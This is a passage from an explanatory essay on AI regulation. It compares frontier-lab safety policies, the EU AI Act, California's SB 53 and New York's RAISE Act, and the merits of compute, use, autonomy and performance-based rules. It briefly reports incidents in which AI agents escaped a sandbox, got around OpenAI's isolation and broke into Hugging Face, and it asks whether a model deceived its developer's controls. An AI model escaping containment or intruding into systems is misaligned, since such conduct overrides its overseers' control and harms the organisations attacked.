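The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, which SaferAI's own researchers helped devise, and the frameworks are newer than nuclear safety rules. The scores also measure written policies, so a company could do better or worse in practice. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its score of 34 percent may no longer apply.

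Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, which it must do to set a risk threshold. Most scored close to zero on looking for dangers they hadn't already thought of. That is a serious weakness in a system built on threat models, because companies don't set thresholds for threats they haven't thought of. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development.

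### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy was firmer. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it committed the company to pausing development and deployment if adequate safeguards weren't in place before its models reached the next level. Conditions for halting became common in such frameworks, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment. Its policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company no longer promises to meet the industry standard alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research, though it acknowledges that this hasn't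 happened yet.

The argument could be correct, but every leading developer can use it, and if they all do, none will stop. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and a clear lead, or if all its close competitors can show that they have catastrophic risk under control and Anthropic hasn't yet matched them. In a close race against a careless rival, which is the most worrying case, it says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

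Karnofsky (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the old promise was never absolute, because Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Still, an explicit promise makes it easier for outsiders to notice when a company breaks it. METR attributed the low risk from Anthropic's models mainly to their limited capabilities, so noticing broken promises matters more as models improve.

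Nine months later, on 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This counts against the suspicion that the company would never hold back without a binding promise. But the pause covers only general release, and Amodei still considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable. He instead wants legislation that would slow frontier AI development, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

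### OpenAI's safety cases and staged reviews

OpenAI has moved toward checking models earlier. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about a system's risks, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that such arguments are hard to make rigorous for AI because each new level of capability brings unexpected behavior.

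In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, use by staff, and release to the public, with a review between stages. During research, the main protection is isolation. Before and during staff use, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and monitors it closely. For public release, OpenAI adds protection against large-scale misuse.

Requiring a safety case fits the evidence better than relying on a single capability score, because the same model can be safe enough for research in a sealed environment but not for release to a billion people. A safety case has to cover what the model can access, who uses it and how good its safeguards are, as well as its capabilities. A company could also require one for a weak model in a powerful position, although OpenAI's proposal concerns the training of frontier models.

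OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but that might not have helped much with September's sandbox escape, when staff took hours to act on the alarm. The more relevant new safeguard, described in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), automatically stops training if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

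## Laws that sort AI by computing power or by use

OpenAI wrote the threshold that Astra crossed and could have changed it. A law takes that choice away from the company, but lawmakers then have to decide which AI systems the law covers. So far they have mostly done this in two ways. A compute threshold uses training computation as a stand-in for capability and covers any model trained with more than a set amount. A use-based tier covers systems that do a particular task, such as screening job applicants, whatever their capability. The European Union's AI Act contains both.

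### Europe's line at 10^25 operations

The Act's compute threshold applies to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their products. If training a model took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication), the law presumes that the model is among the most capable and treats it as posing "systemic risk". This test appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the latest changes marked.

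A common rule of thumb shows how much that is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

GPT-J, the 6-billion-parameter model behind the Belgian man's chatbot, would have reached the computing threshold only after training on about 280 trillion tokens (word fragments), roughly 700 times as many as its developers used. A model with 500 billion parameters would reach it after about 3.3 trillion.

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

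Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks they pose across the EU. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. These duties began on 2 August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market. Enforcement of the Act started on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

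### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

The two American state laws, *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate), set their threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and count any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total. Their texts are nearly identical in places.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
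|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Every developer above the line | Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Main duties | Test models, reduce systemic risks, secure models | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish summaries of risk assessments | The same, and file a disclosure statement with the state |
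| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Start date | 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Developers above the compute line but below the revenue line have lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents.

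Both states define catastrophic risk as the risk that a frontier model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control.

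These are mainly disclosure laws. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standard for a company's framework, so a company can comply by publishing a weak one and following it. Fines reach $1 million per violation in California, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and $3 million for repeat violations in New York. For a company with $500 million in revenue, $3 million is 0.6 percent of a year's sales.

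New York's original RAISE bill would have gone further by barring developers from deploying models that posed unreasonable risks of death or injury, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026). The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 (Davis Polk, 2026), does not include that ban. But both states' laws do cover models that a company uses only internally, and the Hugging Face break-in is a good argument for covering them.

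### The EU's high-risk list

The Act's use-based tier lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. It names specific uses within each area. Under essential services, for example, it includes AI that public authorities use to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" benefits. A separate branch covers AI that serves as a safety component in certain products, such as elevators and medical devices.

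Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout a system's life, check the quality of its data, build in automatic logging and write technical documentation. Before a system is sold or used, they must test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they set in advance. A system can be exempted from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people.

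The European Commission can add uses to the list. When it does, it must consider factors similar to those in the harm formula, including how widely people use the system (N), how autonomously it acts and whether a person can override it (c), and how badly it could hurt people and whether anyone could reverse the outcome (s). It must also consider harm that has already happened, how much the people affected depend on the result, and how vulnerable they are, but capability isn't one of the factors.

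However, the Commission can add uses only within the eight existing areas. Share trading and companion chatbots fit none of them, so adding either would probably require new legislation.

### The part that Europe postponed

The duties for listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus delayed them to 2 December 2027, and delayed the duties for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) gives 27 July 2026 as the date the amendment took effect, six days before the duties for listed uses would have started.

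The EU postponed the part of its AI Act that covers weaker systems in sensitive roles but kept the duties for the most powerful models. Lawmakers might have done the opposite if they had set their priorities by the harm AI has done so far. The Dutch childcare benefits model is the kind of system the Act's high-risk list describes, and it harmed far more people than any known incident involving a frontier agent.

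The stated reason, in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), was that the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that would check compliance. This is a drawback of use-based rules, because the high-risk list covers uses from exam grading to ambulance dispatch, and each needs its own standard for what is good enough. Only a handful of companies train models above the compute threshold, so regulators can deal with each one directly.

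A high-risk system that is already in use when the duties begin has to comply only if its design changes significantly, which gives companies a reason to leave old systems unchanged. Older systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Until then, a government could keep running an older learning system that wrongly reclaims benefits without breaking these particular rules.

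### A ban on "nudify" apps

Since 2 December 2026, the same amendment has also banned anyone from selling or supplying an AI system in the EU for making realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or for making child sexual abuse material. Fines reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover (Euronews (2026)).

The ban has no compute threshold. A threshold would have defeated its purpose, because image models that anyone can download and run on a home computer are capable enough for a nudify app. A frontier model might make a slightly more convincing picture, but a picture that convinces a victim's classmates is already harmful.

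The developer of a general-purpose image generator is also liable if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification, and if the developer hasn't taken reasonable measures to prevent them. Suitable measures include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse and blocking certain outputs. The European Parliament and Council add that the ban should not stop developers from improving image generation in general. The rule therefore depends on use and safeguards, and applies equally to a two-person startup and to Google.

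Enforcement will be harder, because an anonymous developer outside Europe may ignore the fine and nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. The AI Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate therefore probably doesn't violate the Act, and the victim would have to rely on criminal or privacy law.

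### Which cases the rules would have reached

The table shows how each kind of rule would have applied to the earlier cases had it been in force at the time. The use-based column follows the EU's AI Act.

| Case | Compute thresholds | Company capability thresholds | Use-based tiers | Law that already applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | No. It involved no trained model | No. It had no dangerous capability | Probably not. Reclaiming benefits is a listed use, but a hand-written rule may not count as AI | Welfare law, which averaging broke |
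| Boeing 737 MAX | No. MCAS followed a fixed rule | No | No. MCAS probably isn't AI, and the Act leaves airliners to aviation law | Aircraft certification |
| Knight Capital | No. The router was ordinary code | No | No. Trading isn't a listed use | The SEC's market access rule |
| Level 2 driving | No. A driving system isn't a general-purpose model | No | Very little. The Act leaves cars to vehicle law | Vehicle safety and recall law |
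| Chatbot deaths | EU: probably for GPT-4o, not for Eliza. US states: no | No. The thresholds cover other dangers | Mostly no. Chatbots must disclose that they are AI, and a ban on exploiting vulnerable people might apply | Consumer protection and liability law |
| Agent incidents of 2026 | US states: yes. EU: doubtful for an unreleased model | Yes, since they cover hacking | No. Hacking tests aren't a listed use | Laws against computer intrusion |

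The EU's list describes Robodebt's job almost exactly, but the Act defines AI as a system that "infers" how to produce its output. Its introductory notes exclude software that only carries out rules written by people, such as Robodebt's rule of dividing a year's pay by 26. The Dutch tax authority's model learned from data, so the Act would very likely have covered it. An agency could therefore avoid the high-risk duties by choosing cruder software, even if it made more mistakes.

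Whether these laws address harm from chatbots depends on how each defines the danger. OpenAI hasn't published how much computation it used to train GPT-4o, but it was probably above the EU's threshold. The EU's definition of systemic risk includes effects on public health, and its definition of a serious incident includes a death that AI leads to indirectly. OpenAI would therefore have had a duty to assess the danger to suicidal users. The American laws wouldn't have helped, because a suicide after a long conversation isn't a mass-casualty event and doesn't involve any of the three kinds of conduct they list. The model involved in the Belgian death was hundreds of times below the EU's threshold.

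SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI had to publish a framework and follow it. Whether it also had to report the break-in is less clear. Nobody was hurt and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so the remaining ground for a report is that a model used deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk. The agents did get around OpenAI's isolation, but lawyers could argue about whether they deceived anyone. How the EU's Act applies is also uncertain, because it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market but requires developers to assess risks from development.

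The many cells marked "no" are weak evidence of a need for another AI law. Boeing and Knight were subject to detailed rules written for their industries. Those rules failed because Boeing made a bad assumption that regulators didn't test, and Knight lacked controls that the SEC already required. A second regulator that knew less about airplanes might not have helped. The regulatory gap is wider for chatbots, which had no specialized regulator, and for public agencies that automate decisions about people with little power to object.

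### In defense of counting computation

A compute threshold misses almost every case in that table in which people are known to have died. Its defenders would say that lawmakers designed it for other events. California's SB 53 concerns catastrophes, and the legislature wrote that it wanted to track the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. In a legislative bill analysis, supporters stress that SB 53 applies only to companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

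Computation also has a practical advantage, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, while a hacking test has to wait until the model exists. California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, and lawmakers told it to prefer ones that a developer can apply in advance, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify. Computation does well on the first two criteria and fairly well on the third. A data center with 100,000 chips, each completing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would need about 29 days to reach 10^26 operations, which is hard to do by accident or without anyone noticing the electricity use.

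The compute threshold also doesn't have to measure danger accurately. In the American laws, it only determines which companies must look for danger. Those companies' frameworks must then define capability thresholds and describe how the company tests for them. A developer whose harmless model exceeds the compute threshold has to publish some documents, which is a small burden if the threshold also covers the few models that could cause a catastrophe.

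This defense works only if the dangerous models are above the computing-power threshold, and there are several reasons to expect that fewer of them will be.

### Efficient models and agents made of parts

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If efficiency tripled every year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. Soon after that, it would require less computation than even the European threshold of 10^25. In SB 53's findings, the California legislature acknowledges that models behind the frontier may someday pose catastrophic risk and that the state may then need another law.

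A company can also train a small model on the answers of a large one. California's definition counts the computation used to train a model and to change it later, but doesn't mention the computation another model used to write the training data. None of the three laws' triggers counts the computation a model uses while answering, although models can solve harder problems if they reason for longer.

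Agents are a bigger problem for compute thresholds. Suppose a company builds an agent from four models that each took 4 × 10^25 operations to train. The total, 1.6 × 10^26, is above the American threshold, but no single model is. The company then gives the agent a web browser, a password manager and a bank account. These additions require almost no training, yet they determine much of the damage the agent could do. The company also may not have trained any of the models itself, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose duties only on developers.

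Matias and Zhang make this argument about New York's law in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026). They consider a June 2026 demonstration more worrying than the Hugging Face break-in. Researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The models don't need a company's servers, so no developer would be in a position to notice and report an attack. The demonstration doesn't show that criminals are doing this, but it undermines the assumption that dangerous cyberattacks require a frontier model.

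The revenue test creates another gap. A lab that has raised billions but sells nothing has only the lighter duties, however powerful its models are. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post about the proposed federal FRONTIER Act, reports that the bill would close this gap by applying its basic duties to any developer above the compute line.

An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University makes a more fundamental criticism. It objects to writing rules by starting from what a model can do and imagining how that might lead to harm. It recommends starting from harm to people and working backward through everything that contributed, including staff, procedures and other organizations. It also recommends that organizations deploying AI assess each use, with help from outside experts.

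This approach fits Robodebt very well, since much of the harm came from decisions outside the software. It is less convincing for misuse, because a criminal who deploys a model to write a worm won't carry out an impact assessment. For such attacks, the developer may be the only party able to add a safeguard before harm occurs.

### Triggers based on autonomy, context and tools

Matias and Zhang recommend basing rules on how autonomous a system is, where people deploy it, and what tools it can use. They also want incident reports from everyone in the supply chain, including the businesses that run agents. They describe an earlier version of the RAISE Act, but their objection to compute thresholds also applies to the final version.

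These triggers are much closer to what mattered in the cases. A rule about tools would apply when a company connects a model to a bank account, whatever the model's size. If the rule also covered ordinary software, it would have applied to Knight's router, and perhaps to MCAS when Boeing increased how far it could move the stabilizer.

Triggers based on an agent's permissions are also much harder to administer than computing thresholds. A business can change those permissions in a settings menu, so a system could enter and leave the regulated category several times a day. Its developer can't know in advance what customers will connect to it. Matias and Zhang report that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. If there were 200,000 and a regulator could review 500 a year, reviewing them all would take 400 years. The regulator would need a way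 to exempt nearly all of them, and each exemption would be open to dispute. Such a trigger is worse than computation on all three of California's criteria, which are whether it can be known in advance, how simple it is and whether outsiders can verify it.

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose a compromise for deciding who may use which AI systems. They rate a system on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of its field, and its purpose and safety record, and assign it the highest tier that any of these ratings indicates. Their autonomy scale runs from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or change its own deployment. Levels 3 and 4 push a system toward the top tier even if its capability alone wouldn't. They would keep training computation as "a floor, not a ceiling", so a large training run could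 raise a system's tier but a small one couldn't lower it.

Taking the highest rating ensures that a system with limited capability but a lot of power to act isn't rated too low, though it will also give many harmless systems a high rating. Toh and Jain write about language models and agents, but if their method were applied to all software, it would rate a simple trading program near the top because the program acts alone in a high-stakes field. It would do the same for thousands of programs that have worked without trouble for years.

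### Proof of performance before authority

Another option is a minimum performance requirement, under which a system must be shown to perform well enough before anyone gives it authority. This works in the opposite direction from a capability threshold, because it excludes systems that are too weak for the job. For example, the EU requires high-risk systems to be tested against thresholds set in advance, although it leaves those thresholds to developers and to standards that are behind schedule.

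Robodebt, the British voice check and the original MCAS would have failed almost any sensible test. The organizations behind them had evidence of the problems or could easily have collected it, but nothing forced them to stop because of it.

A system's score depends heavily on the choice of test. If DHS had defined accuracy as applying the averaging formula correctly, Robodebt might have scored close to 100 percent. An agency that ignored its lawyers could also choose a test that its system would easily pass. Many developers of systems on the EU's high-risk list check their own compliance, and the Knight First Amendment Institute essay criticizes the Act for relying on companies to assess themselves.

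The rarer a harm is, the more driving it takes to show that a self-driving fleet causes less of it than human drivers do. Even a fleet with no crashes must drive about three times the average distance between human crashes to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it is safer. In the IIHS study, human drivers had 4.06 police-reportable crashes per million miles, so a fleet with no crashes would need about 740,000 miles. Human drivers had about one fatal crash per 45 million miles, so showing a lower rate of fatal crashes would take about 135 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would need 27 years to cover that distance.

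A regulator could instead grant authority in stages, letting a company run more cars or enter more cities as its record improves. This would work well for frequent, limited harms like minor crashes and wrong debt notices. It would be nearly useless against catastrophes, since no number of successful days can show that a model won't cause one given the opportunity. Strict tests also favor companies that can afford millions of miles of driving, and delaying a system that is safer than what it replaces leads to more deaths.

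### Reviews after something goes wrong

Regulators can also wait for evidence and respond to it. Incident reports under SB 53 and the RAISE Act are meant to make that possible, and a proposed New York State Senate bill would have officials review their rules each year in light of critical safety incidents. The EU already reviews its high-risk list and its prohibitions annually. The nudify ban shows how quickly this can work. Lawmakers attached it to the Omnibus, and it applied about a year after the Commission proposed that package.

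Officials can conduct a review of this kind without knowing whether harm rises with capability. They can respond to a bad averaging rule and a bad frontier model in the same way, provided that they hear about both. But they act only after somebody has been hurt. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX only after its second crash. Grounding it after the first would have prevented the second, which killed 157 people.

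The California and New York laws also depend on companies reporting their own failures. Matias and Zhang warn that New York's RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and they recommend making reports less burdensome to file. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so a developer that doesn't look hard for incidents may never have to report them. New York partly closes this gap by starting its 72-hour deadline when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. Both states define critical incidents so narrowly that many near misses don't qualify, even though a near miss may be the only warning a regulator gets before a catastrophe.
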